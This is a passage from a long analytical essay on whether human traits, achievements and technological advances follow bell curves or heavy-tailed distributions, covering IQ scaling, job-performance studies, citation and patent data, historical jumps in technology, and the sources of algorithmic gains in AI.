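The constants k and λ make the probabilities add up to 1 and give the correct average. The factor m(y), which reflects the scale of measurement, is constant when equal differences matter and 1/y when equal ratios matter.

| What the process preserves | f(y) | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lowest and highest possible values | none | Flat |
| The mean of a positive quantity | y | Exponential |
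| The variance around a mean μ | (y − μ)² | Normal |
| The average logarithm, above a minimum | log y | Power law |
| The mean and the average logarithm | y and log y | Gamma |

For the power law, m(y) is 1/y and e^(−λ log y) equals y^(−λ), so p(y) is proportional to y^(−(1+λ)) and the tail index is λ. The same mathematics gives the log-normal when the function is (log y − c)² and the scale is 1/y. Holmes and Ariew include the log-normal among the distributions that maximum entropy covers. This solves the mathematical part of Lyon's problem but doesn't explain why a process would preserve the variance of a logarithm.

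In *How to read probability distributions as statements about process*, Frank (2014) develops the idea that each common distribution corresponds to a scale of measurement. This means asking which facts the process behind a quantity preserves, and on which scale. In the earlier model of firms that double or halve, for instance, the steps are equal on a logarithmic scale and the floor stops the average logarithm from drifting downwards, so the result is a power law.

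A maximum-entropy account explains a distribution only if there is separate evidence for the constraint. Any distribution has maximum entropy under some constraint, since fixing the average of f(y) = −log p(y) returns p(y). Inferring from a power law alone that the process must preserve the average logarithm therefore only restates the power law. Frank warns of a related mistake, treating a model's fit to the data as strong evidence for its mechanism. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, goes further and denies that assigning a probability to an outcome, or to a collection of outcomes, explains it.

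### Distributions made for pen and paper

*On confusing priors with models* argues that a few distributions are so popular partly because they are convenient. De Moivre had to collect data and calculate by hand, so a curve that needed only a mean and a standard deviation saved him a lot of work. Later statisticians added other named distributions, such as Student's t, and kept those that were both easy to handle and reasonably realistic. The essay argues that users can no longer separate the convenient mathematics from the assumptions about the world.

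The case against any default has some historical support. Lyon recounts that Charles Sanders Peirce analysed 24 sets of 500 reaction times in 1873 and concluded that all were normally distributed. Edwin Wilson and Margaret Hilferty reanalysed the data in 1929 and found that none of the sets were normal.

The essay would replace named distributions with flexible models, such as neural networks, that can fit any shape. But a flexible model can learn about the tail only from data in the tail. A neural network fitted to a calm decade of stock prices would have given no better warning of the March 2020 crash, which the essay uses as evidence against simple assumptions, than a named distribution. The essay also concedes that a named distribution is no worse than any other model that predicts new data equally well. The engineer reasonably defends the normal distribution because it makes hard calculations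 manageable where it fits closely enough. We can check that fit in the middle of the data but rarely in the tails.

### A test for a small data set

The essay uses invented liver weights for 18 Frenchmen, ranging from 0.9 to 2.8 kg, with a mean of 1.43 kg and a standard deviation of 0.48 kg. An imaginary surgeon fits a normal distribution to them and reads off a minimum of 0.05 kg and a maximum of 2.8 kg. But a normal distribution has no minimum or maximum, and these are simply the points about three standard deviations from the mean.

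The first question is how the factors that affect a quantity combine. Livers grow by cell division, which is multiplicative, so a log-normal distribution of liver sizes is plausible. But a disease can also enlarge a liver, and neither the normal nor the log-normal fits a single large cause like that.

The next step is to plot the logarithms, which are less lopsided than the original data. On the original scale, the lightest liver is 1.1 standard deviations below the mean and the heaviest is 2.9 above it. On the logarithmic scale, the distances are 1.4 and 2.4. A liver of 2.8 kg or more would turn up in about 4 percent of samples of this size from the fitted normal distribution and in about 15 percent from the fitted log-normal. This favours the log-normal only slightly.

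The sample gives no sign that one liver could outweigh all the others combined. The heaviest makes up 11 percent of the total weight, about twice an equal share, and leaving it out lowers the mean by only 6 percent. In a sample of 18 from a power law with a tail index of 1.3, like that of American cities, the largest value would typically make up roughly a quarter of the total.

Finally, the sample is too small to show how common extreme livers are. Eighteen livers have less than a 2 percent chance of including a one-in-a-thousand case. And because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation, no value in a sample of 18 can be more than 4.0 sample standard deviations above the sample mean, whatever the distribution. The absence of a six-standard-deviation liver is therefore no evidence that such livers are rare. The chance of a liver heavier than 4 kg is about 1 in 28 million under the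 fitted normal distribution and about 1 in 4,900 under the fitted log-normal. We would need thousands of livers to find out by counting which figure is closer.

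## What measurements of people show

Eighteen livers are too few to establish the shape of a distribution, but psychologists and management researchers have data on hundreds of thousands of people. *The Unicorn, The Normal Curve, and Other Improbable Creatures* (Micceri, 1989) examined 440 large-sample sets of scores from achievement tests and psychological measures. Every set was significantly non-normal at the 0.01 level, meaning that scores from a truly normal distribution would fit the curve that badly less than 1 percent of the time.

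The distributions differed from the normal in several ways. Some had tails as light as those of a flat distribution, in which no value lies more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean. Others had tails as heavy as those of a double exponential, which consists of two exponential curves back to back. In a double exponential, about 1 value in 2,400 lies more than five standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1 in 3.5 million in a normal distribution. Some of the distributions were also very lopsided or had more than one peak.

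The range of shapes that Micceri found is better evidence against a normal default than the rejection of all 440 distributions, because a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial departure from normality. The distribution of heads in 100 coin tosses, for example, differs from the normal curve by at most 0.040. On the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a sample of n values fails at the 0.01 level if its largest gap from the curve exceeds about 1.63/√n, so anyone who repeated the 100 tosses 1,700 times would usually have to reject the normal distribution. Test scores can't be exactly normal either, since they are usually whole numbers with a minimum and a maximum.

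### How a scale produces a bell curve

IQ scores do follow a normal distribution closely, because test designers assign them that way. The designers first give the test to a large reference group of people of similar age. They then convert each result in three steps:

1. Count the correct answers. This is the raw score.
2. Find its rank p, the share of the group with a lower raw score plus half the share with the same one.
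3. Find the point z on the standard normal curve that has a share p of the distribution below it, so that Φ(z) = p, and assign an IQ of 100 + 15z.

The table applies these steps to an invented vocabulary test with 60 fairly easy questions.

| Correct answers | Rank | z | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.3% | −2 | 70 |
| 40 | 15.9% | −1 | 85 |
| 50 | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 55 | 84.1% | 1 | 115 |
| 58 | 97.7% | 2 | 130 |

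The raw scores are lopsided, with a long tail of low results, but the IQs are symmetric. Going from an IQ of 70 to 85 takes 16 more correct answers, while going from 115 to 130 takes only three more.

The same procedure would turn wealth into a bell curve. If you ranked a million people by wealth, the richest would get a "wealth quotient" of 173, and would still get 173 after becoming a hundred times richer.

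Some test designers only shift and stretch the raw scores instead of using ranks, and this preserves the shape of the distribution. But their choice of questions still affects that shape, because easy questions bunch people near the top and hard ones near the bottom.

IQ can still predict school grades or success at work, because the scale keeps people in the order of their raw scores. But the scale's bell shape is not evidence that ability itself is normally distributed. An IQ of 160 means a rank of about 1 in 32,000, and even that rank is an extrapolation, because reference groups usually contain a few thousand people.

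*The Myth of the Bell Curve* argues that defenders of inequality use the curve to justify the status quo, most often in education. Grading on a curve, for example, guarantees a fixed share of low marks no matter how much the pupils learn.

Employers and researchers have similarly adjusted data on job performance to fit a bell curve. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) cites studies from the 1950s and 1960s that forced supervisors' ratings into a roughly normal distribution. When a supervisor put most employees in one category, researchers tended to blame the supervisor's bias. If one employee made a disproportionate share of a firm's sales, the standard advice was to drop that person from the data or change the figure to something more "reasonable". A bell curve in data adjusted this way is little evidence that the employees' performance was normally distributed.

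### Counting what people produce

O'Boyle and Aguinis avoided this problem by using results that mattered to people's careers instead of supervisors' ratings. In four studies, they counted researchers' articles in the top five journals of each field, entertainers' award nominations, politicians' terms or years in office, and athletes' goals and wins. In a fifth, they counted athletes' errors and penalties. For each sample, they checked whether a normal distribution or a power law fitted better.

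| Group | Samples | People | Samples in which the power law fitted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 54 | 490,185 | 54 |
| Entertainers | 42 | 17,750 | 42 |
| Politicians | 42 | 42,745 | 31 |
| Athletes, achievements | 43 | 25,283 | 42 |
| Athletes, errors and penalties | 17 | 57,300 | 17 |

The power law fitted better in 186 of the 198 samples. The 11 exceptions among politicians each covered a single legislature at one point in time, with fewer than 200 members. Differences in career length don't explain the overall result, since the power law also fitted better in most comparisons within one team and one season (84 of 94 for achievements and 52 of 67 for errors and penalties).

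The normal distribution clearly does not fit these data. Over nine and a half years, 25,006 agricultural researchers published an average of 1.91 articles each in the top journals, with a standard deviation of 2.54. In a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, 23 percent of the researchers would have a negative number of articles. About 35 would be more than three standard deviations above the mean, but 460 were. If Grammy nominations were normally distributed, we would expect 5 of the 3,313 nominees to have more than ten, but 64 did. Similarly, we would expect 13 of 8,976 members of the US House of Representatives to serve more than 13 terms, but 173 did.

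The evidence for a power law is much weaker, because O'Boyle and Aguinis compared it only with the normal distribution. In their data, 1 in 54 researchers, 1 in 52 nominees and 1 in 52 representatives were more than three standard deviations above the mean. Those rates are close to the 1 in 55 expected from an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed. A power law with a tail index of 3 would put 1 in 69 above that threshold.

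The margins of victory are also less impressive than they look. O'Boyle and Aguinis measured misfit with the chi-square statistic, which sorts the data into bins and adds up

(observed − expected)²/expected.

If the normal curve predicts a trillionth of a person in a bin, a single person there adds a trillion to the total misfit. In the data on researchers, the average misfit was 44 trillion for the normal distribution and 23,888 for the power law. A good fit would give a misfit close to the number of bins, so the power law fitted badly too.

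### Does the skew come from the measure?

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, reply that many large departures from normality are artefacts of measurement. They argue that a measure of job performance should reflect behaviour, combine several behaviours, and cover the full range of performers and performance. It should also cover a fixed period and comparable jobs, and motivational forces shouldn't distort it. In data from workplaces, laboratories and athletics, and in computer simulations, they found that a normal distribution fitted better when a measure came closer to meeting these criteria, while a highly skewed one could fit better when it failed one or more of them.

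The requirement to include the full range of performers is a serious problem for O'Boyle and Aguinis, who counted only researchers who had published in a leading journal and only entertainers with a nomination or similar honour. Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, describes sampling from the upper tail of a normal distribution as the key demonstration in the reply.

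If talent is normally distributed and only people more than two standard deviations above the mean enter the data, most of them will be just above the cutoff, so about 61 percent will fall below the group's own mean. About 1 in 64 will be more than three of the group's standard deviations above that mean, almost the same proportion as among the Grammy nominees. Selection alone can therefore produce much of the reported excess, but it can't make a thin tail heavy, because it removes people from the bottom and leaves the top unchanged.

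However, the criteria partly build in the bell curve, because the central limit theorem pushes a measure that adds up many separate behaviours towards a normal distribution. Beck and colleagues also use "performance" to mean what people do at work, whereas O'Boyle and Aguinis count the results. Scientists' working habits could be close to normally distributed even if their publication counts are very unequal. Measuring behaviour is better for judging an employee's conduct, but working out how much research depends on a few people requires counting results.

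### Which skewed distribution?

*Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven distributions, a wider choice than in *The Best and the Rest* five years earlier. It used 229 samples with about 625,000 people, and this time the occupations included bank tellers, call centre employees, grocery checkers and electrical wirers. The last column of the table gives the share of output held by the top tenth in the paper's illustrations. That share depends heavily on the parameters chosen.

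| Distribution | Samples it described best | Share of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with an exponential cutoff | 113 | 64% or 92% |
| Exponential | 58 | 33% |
| Log-normal | 13 | 74% |
| Normal | 11 | 10% |
| Weibull | 8 | not given here |
| Pure power law | 5 | 99.5% |
| Poisson | 0 | 16% |
| Undetermined | 21 | |

The first two distributions account for 171 of the 229 samples, or 75 percent. Both have tails that eventually fall exponentially, so they aren't heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But the top tenth can still produce most of the output under a power law with a cutoff, because the cutoff may be very far out in the tail.

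These classifications are less secure than the table suggests. Joo and colleagues first compared the distributions in pairs and ruled out any that fitted significantly worse than another. If several remained, they chose the one with fewer parameters and, if that left a tie, the one that could take fewer shapes. The last rule favours exponential tails over the log-normal. Comparing fit was enough to classify only 13 of the 54 research fields, and nine of those were log-normal. This is consistent with Downey's suggestion that accomplishment follows a log-normal distribution in many fields. The full procedure did identify the right distribution in 91 percent of simulated data sets, compared with 58 percent without the last rule, but that test assumes that the true distribution is one of the seven.

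Newer data suggest that scientists' publication output is more unequal than an exponential distribution allows. *Success in Science* (2026) cites earlier findings, for 11 European countries and for Poland, that the top 10 percent of scientists produce 50 percent of publications. In an exponential distribution, they would produce 33 percent. A log-normal distribution would match the 50 percent figure with a multiplicative standard deviation of 3.6, which is somewhat above the usual range in the survey by Limpert, Stahel and Abbt.

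Figures like "20 percent of people hold 80 percent of the total" mean little without a comparison to what common distributions produce. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) argues that such imbalances may be a structural property of many distributions rather than something rare. Even in an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, the top 32 percent hold 68 percent of the total.

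The dispute continues partly because people use the same words for different things. According to Nanyang Business School's *Rethinking Talent* (2026), Aguinis was still arguing in a public lecture in February 2026 that performance follows a power law, citing data on nearly a million people. His 2017 paper had found a pure power law in only 5 of 229 samples, but it also notes that he and other colleagues had used "power law" for any heavy-tailed distribution that a small elite clearly dominates. In *Rethinking stardom*, O'Boyle and Götz (2025) criticize studies of star performers for using different definitions and methods. They propose that researchers specify the type of performance, comparison group, period of observation and threshold for counting as a star.

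### How similar people get unequal results

People's output can vary much more than the traits that produce it. One possible reason is that success needs several traits at once. Suppose a scientist's output is proportional to the product of six independent traits, such as choosing good problems, working quickly and writing clearly, and each trait is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Someone two standard deviations above the mean on all six produces 1.4⁶, or about 7.5 times as much as the average person. Someone two standard deviations below the mean on all six produces 0.6⁶, or about a twentieth as much as the average person.

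If the traits are independent, few people are that consistent, and the top 1 percent produce only about 3 percent of the total. If the traits always occurred together, that share would rise to about 8 percent. Multiplying a handful of normal traits therefore produces a clear skew, but a few people do not dominate the total. A commenter on the blog post *normal density is not fractal* (2012) claims that the product of two normal variables looks a lot like a Pareto distribution. The two can look similar on a graph, but the product's tail falls roughly exponentially, which is faster than a Pareto tail.

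Small differences in talent can become very large differences in income when one supplier can serve many customers cheaply and customers prefer the best. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) summarises this idea, which is the economist Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstars. Suppose 100 singers have normally distributed ability, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On average, the best scores about 138 and the second best about 132. If each listener can hear only one live singer nearby, both can earn a living. But if everyone can stream the best singer at the same price and all agree on who that is, the second best earns nothing. Real listeners have different tastes, which reduces the effect, but incomes still depend on the market as well as on ability.

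Early success can also lead to more success. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites a study of research grants in which applicants who narrowly won later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost. Applicants so close to the cutoff should be about equally good, so winning probably caused most of the gap.

A simple model shows how unequal researchers' output can become without any difference in talent. Every researcher starts with one paper, and each paper has the same chance per year of leading to another. Once the average reaches ten papers, the chance that a researcher has more than k papers is 0.9^k. The median researcher then has seven papers, while about one in 100 has more than 44.

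In this model, everyone has the same underlying rate per paper, and feedback alone produces a distribution close to exponential. Joo and colleagues attribute exponential tails to people accumulating results at different rates, and they rule out feedback from early success. An exponential tail therefore can't show which explanation is right.

Most real careers probably involve both talent and luck. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* describes a model in which the size of each success is luck multiplied by a stable personal factor, and the biggest success can come at any point in a career. The model reproduces the distribution of impact in about 2,900 physics careers. One critic objects that the personal factor reflects promotion more than the quality of the work, in which case even the part of success that persists doesn't measure ability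 alone.

An early lead doesn't always last, either. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed studies of top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players and found that exceptional young performers and later world-class adults are largely different people. Cumulative advantage may matter more for grants and citations, where reputation helps directly, than for a chess game or a race.

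### What "humans are normally distributed" can mean

A bell curve is a good approximation for some physical traits, such as height within one sex, but it is unreliable far out in the tails. IQ scores fit a bell curve because they are scaled to do so, and a "wealth quotient" scaled the same way would fit one too. Counts of publications, award nominations and goals scored over a career usually don't fit a bell curve, though their distributions are often less extreme than a power law.

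Measurements of people therefore give only limited support to the first premise of the argument from bell curves, and the support is weakest for measurements of what people produce. A forecaster who reasons from human ability to human achievement has to explain how ability turns into achievement. The choice of measure also determines how wide the human range appears, and so how far an AI system seems to advance between the weakest human performance and the strongest.

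## Whether technical advances come in many small steps or a few large ones

A few researchers can write most of a field's papers while the field advances smoothly, as long as no single paper moves it far. Hanson argues that fields usually advance this way. In his reading of the research on innovation, most of the value comes from many small improvements, with a bigger one now and then, and he expects the same of AI.

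In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson gives railway locomotives as an example of progress that comes mostly in small steps. He says a graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 isn't exactly smooth, but the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He adds that big insights usually need many small ones alongside them before they work well, which smooths progress further.

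Lumpiness matters to forecasters because it affects how much warning they get. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average, a figure Hanson used for illustration. If it depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is about 1 in 200 each year and nearly 10 percent over 20 years. If it takes ten breakthroughs in succession, each with an average wait of 20 years, the average total is still two centuries, but the chance of getting all ten within 20 years is about 1 in 9 million.

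Hanson's best-known dispute on the subject was about AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. It discarded everything people knew about Go and still outplayed earlier programs, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of sudden leaps, took as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change an estimate of how earthquake sizes are distributed, and that one big gain in AI research shouldn't much change the estimate for AI gains either, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

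This reply works for someone who already expects a heavy tail. Suppose 50 past advances follow a power law, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the tail index is 2, with a standard error of about 0.28. Adding one advance ten times the minimum size lowers the estimate to 1.87, well within the margin of error. A second advance of that size lowers it to 1.76.

Hanson's reply doesn't help someone who expects the sizes of advances to be normally distributed, because it assumes that a few advances will be very large. A single observation far enough from the mean is strong evidence against a thin tail, as with the losses at Long-Term Capital Management.

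### What citations measure

Hanson's most concrete evidence is that the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape in every field. He argues that if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually unequal. He said that finding this could change his mind, but he didn't expect it.

*Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) measures how citations are distributed in 14 disciplines, mostly for papers published in 1999. It divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. In all the disciplines, the resulting ratios fall close to a single log-normal curve, and the variance of their logarithms is 1.3.

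By the formula for top shares, the most cited 1 percent of papers on that curve receive about 12 percent of all citations, the top 10 percent about 44 percent, and the top eighth about half. Hanson describes the share of the most cited papers as relatively small. That is fair for individual papers, since even the most cited astronomy paper of 1999 received only about 0.6 percent of its field's citations, but it is harder to defend for the top tenth.

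The shape also varies between fields. The variances for individual disciplines range from 1.0 to 1.8, so the top 1 percent of papers receive 9 to 16 percent of citations, depending on the discipline. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) reported a larger test, which found similar distributions in many fields but too many exceptions to call the pattern universal. The only computing category in the original data was cybernetics, with 704 papers, so the data reveal little about modern machine learning.

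A bigger problem is that citations may not measure the size of an advance. Radicchi and colleagues warn that a paper with more citations relative to its field isn't necessarily more important. Researchers also tend to cite papers that others have already cited, which could produce similar curves in every field even if the fields differ greatly in the size of their advances.

Hanson himself noted another possible objection to his argument. If a paper's citations depended only on its rank within its field, every field would have the same citation curve, even if the best paper was a minor refinement in one field and a revolution in another. He thought this unlikely and wanted to see evidence for it.

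### What inventions are worth

Patent data provide some evidence that citations understate how much inventions differ in value. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) estimated a tail index of 3 to 5 for patent citations and about 0.7 for the financial returns from patents. A lower index means a heavier tail.

When the power-law index is 3, one in 1,000 patents above a given value is worth more than ten times that value, compared with one in five when the index is 0.7. In samples from a pure power law with an index of 0.7, the total value averages only about 3.3 times the value of the best patent, however large the sample.

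Other studies agree that returns are very unequal. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10 percent of cases took between 48 and 93 percent of the total returns in their samples. They conclude that even someone who backs a large number of projects can't average away the risk. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* gives figures from a 1986 study of European patents by the economist Ariel Pakes:

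| Country | Share of value held by the top 10 percent | Share held by the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 47% | 7% |
| United Kingdom | 56% | 3% |
| France | 69% | 2% |

On the citation curve, the bottom half of papers get about 13 percent.

The exact shape of the tail is less certain. Silverberg and Verspagen say their data look log-normal overall but have a heavier tail than a log-normal. In a 1997 study of German patents, Dietmar Harhoff, F. M. Scherer and Katrin Vopel found that a log-normal fitted the most valuable patents better than a power law.

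These figures count against Hanson's claim that most of the value lies in small innovations, at least for patents. But they don't show that progress is jerky. If a field has 10,000 patents, the top tenth is still 1,000 inventions, which could add up to a fairly smooth trend if spread over several decades. The trend would be jerky only if the tail were as heavy as the one Silverberg and Verspagen estimated for returns.

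Profits may also exaggerate how much technical advances differ in size. A slight improvement to a best-selling drug can earn more than a large improvement to a machine that few people buy. Like citations, profits are only an indirect measure of how much a technology improved.

### Costs that fall in normal steps

Records of cost and performance measure improvement directly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer the best evidence that its steps are normally distributed. They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. If yₜ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, their basic model is

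yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation K. This model is called a random walk with drift. Each technology has its own μ and K. The logarithm of transistor cost fell by about 0.50 a year, which means transistors became about 40 percent cheaper each year, while milk became only about 2 percent cheaper. The shocks are permanent, so an unusually good year lowers the cost in every later year.

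Farmer and Lafond tested the model by pretending to stand at various dates in the past. Each time, they estimated μ and K from the latest five yearly changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. If the model is right, the average squared error τ years ahead, divided by the estimated variance of the shocks, should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

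where m is the number of yearly changes used, in this case five. The first term in the second bracket, τ, comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The other, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the trend, and the factor in front comes from having to estimate K. The formula gives 2.4 for forecasts one year ahead and 60 for forecasts ten years ahead.

The real errors grew with time much as predicted, but they were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond therefore let 63 percent of each year's shock carry over into the following year's change. They chose that figure to match the size of the errors, but direct estimates for individual technologies averaged about 25 percent. With the adjustment, the errors for all the technologies and time spans fitted a single predicted curve, a Student t distribution with a tail index of 4. This distribution is heavy-tailed even though the model's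 steps are normal, because K is unknown, as in Jaynes's example of ten past observations.

The evidence that the steps themselves have thin tails is weaker than the fit suggests. Farmer and Lafond report little sign of heavy tails. But in their simulations, heavy-tailed shocks increased forecast errors mainly over short time spans, so accurate long-range forecasts can't rule such shocks out. The actual errors one and two years ahead were larger than the adjusted model predicted, though chance could explain the difference. The 53 records also contain fewer than 1,000 yearly changes in total, too few to show how often a one-in-ten-thousand step occurs.

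Taken literally, the model implies that large jumps are practically impossible. The cost of solar modules fell by about 10 percent a year, with a standard deviation, K, of about 0.15. For a single year to bring an extra ten years of progress, the cost would have to fall by 6.7 standard deviations more than average. In a normal distribution, that happens about once in 76 billion years.

### Jumps in the historical record

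AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps of this size in 38 trends across about 21 areas of technology. It measured jumps in years, as the group's earlier paper did. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years.

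They counted 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were at least 100 years. Many of these came from trends so noisy or sparse that the jump might not mean much. Only 20 of the 88 were clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend, and 14 of those were at least 100 years. The same event can cause jumps in several trends, so those 14 came from ten events:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
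|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
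| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

These findings replace that paper's much lower count of around five. Grace (2020) says in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump, and such jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress. That average is compatible with Hanson's view that the biggest steps are a small part of total progress, but not with a thin-tailed distribution of step sizes.

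The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a random set of trends would probably have fewer. The size of a jump can also depend on which curve they projected forward. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's ships had been growing faster and faster, and a curve that allows for this reduces the jump to 11 or 13 years.

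Several jumps came from ordinary progress that crossed a threshold. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that ocean liners reached in 1909. Planes became faster every year, but until 1919 none could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. The first plane to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record for crossing the ocean reflected 16 years of gains in plane speed all at once.

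The missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to be launched at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest plane on the list flew at 288 knots. Anyone who watched the ranges and speeds of rockets improve could have predicted the jump years ahead. Normally distributed steps in one measure can therefore cause a jump in another, and a forecaster who checks only the first measure will miss the jump.

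Nuclear weapons depended on new physics and on reaching a threshold. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so the many small improvements in theory and engineering produced no explosion until all of them were in place. Yet AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the bombs made an explosion of a given size cheaper.

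Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, had the most jumps, with an average of 4.6 each compared with 0.7 for all other measures. For example, the first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

This pattern may partly explain why Farmer and Lafond's model fits so well. Every manufacturer tries to reduce costs, and a low cost depends on many parts and processes at once. But a record for size or altitude can jump as soon as someone will pay for it. The German army built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

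Neither of the AI trends in the study, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of image-recognition systems, contained a jump of ten years. Grace cautions that two trends are not many. She also lists an important question that the project left open, how the sizes of all the steps in a trend, including the small ones, are distributed. She notes that if they followed a recognisable curve, it could help estimate the chance of a rare large step. The argument from bell curves assumes an answer to that question.

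### A jump at some point and a jump at a given point

To avoid hand-picking cases, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology for *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He judged whether each had a jump in its progress, mostly from its Wikipedia entry. He concluded that 19 did, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the technologies.

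That is lower than the 32 percent of trends in which AI Impacts found a large, clear jump, as one would expect from a less selective sample. Sempere guessed that only about a third of his 12 big jumps, or about 8 percent of the 50 technologies, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. But his yearly rate for big jumps is about 1 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for AI Impacts' large, clear jumps. He based his rate on an average of 88 years before the first big jump, leaving out printing and counting from no earlier than 1750.

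The two rates don't really conflict. Sempere's 1 percent applies only to technologies that eventually jump, which nobody can identify in advance. If one technology in ten eventually jumps, the overall rate is again about 0.1 percent a year.

Sempere's verdicts depend heavily on personal judgement, and he admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. In a comment, someone on the AI Impacts side compared the two projects' findings on the eight technologies both had covered. Sempere had listed seven as plausibly having a big jump, while AI Impacts had found jumps in only three.

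Another commenter thought the distinction was almost useless for assessing risk, because with enough archival research nearly any development can look continuous to the specialists who worked on it. The commenter asked whether the growth of large ships would have seemed continuous to people in Tokugawa Japan or to the Aztecs. It is fair to warn against taking comfort from smooth graphs, but specialists can still use them to help estimate how large the next step is likely to be.

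The most important reply to Sempere is that, even if his 24 percent is right, a jump at some point in a technology's history is much more likely than a jump at one particular point, such as when AI reaches human level. Sempere himself guessed that AI had a 30 percent chance of a large, clear jump at some time, with a yearly chance of about 2 percent if it was going to have one. That comes to about a 3 percent chance in any particular five-year period.

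The reply adds that AI is an old field with many people working on it, so it should have fewer easy discoveries left than aviation had in 1903. But several abilities, including writing code and persuading people, could matter strategically, and a jump in any of them might be enough. Sempere also notes that his rates may hold only as long as humans do the research.

### Where AI's efficiency gains came from

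Older evidence on algorithms mostly favours small steps. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown cite Grace's 2013 survey of programs for chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve from year to year.

Newer work on language models suggests that a few innovations mattered far more than the rest. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach the same performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations were responsible.

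In one study, researchers started with a small language model and changed one component at a time, measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same level of performance. Most of the improvements they tested were worth less than a factor of two. If the gains had multiplied as independent factors do, together they would have made the model 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but the measured figure was 7.9. So the fact that improvements are usually given as percentages isn't enough reason to expect a log-normal distribution.

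Small improvements therefore left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues next compared two designs at several sizes. The LSTM, an older kind of network, reads text one piece at a time, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, can process all the pieces at once. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one.

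The table below breaks down the total gain when these curves are extended to the computing budgets of 2023. Because the factors multiply, the shares are shares of the logarithm of that gain.

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
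| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All of these together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

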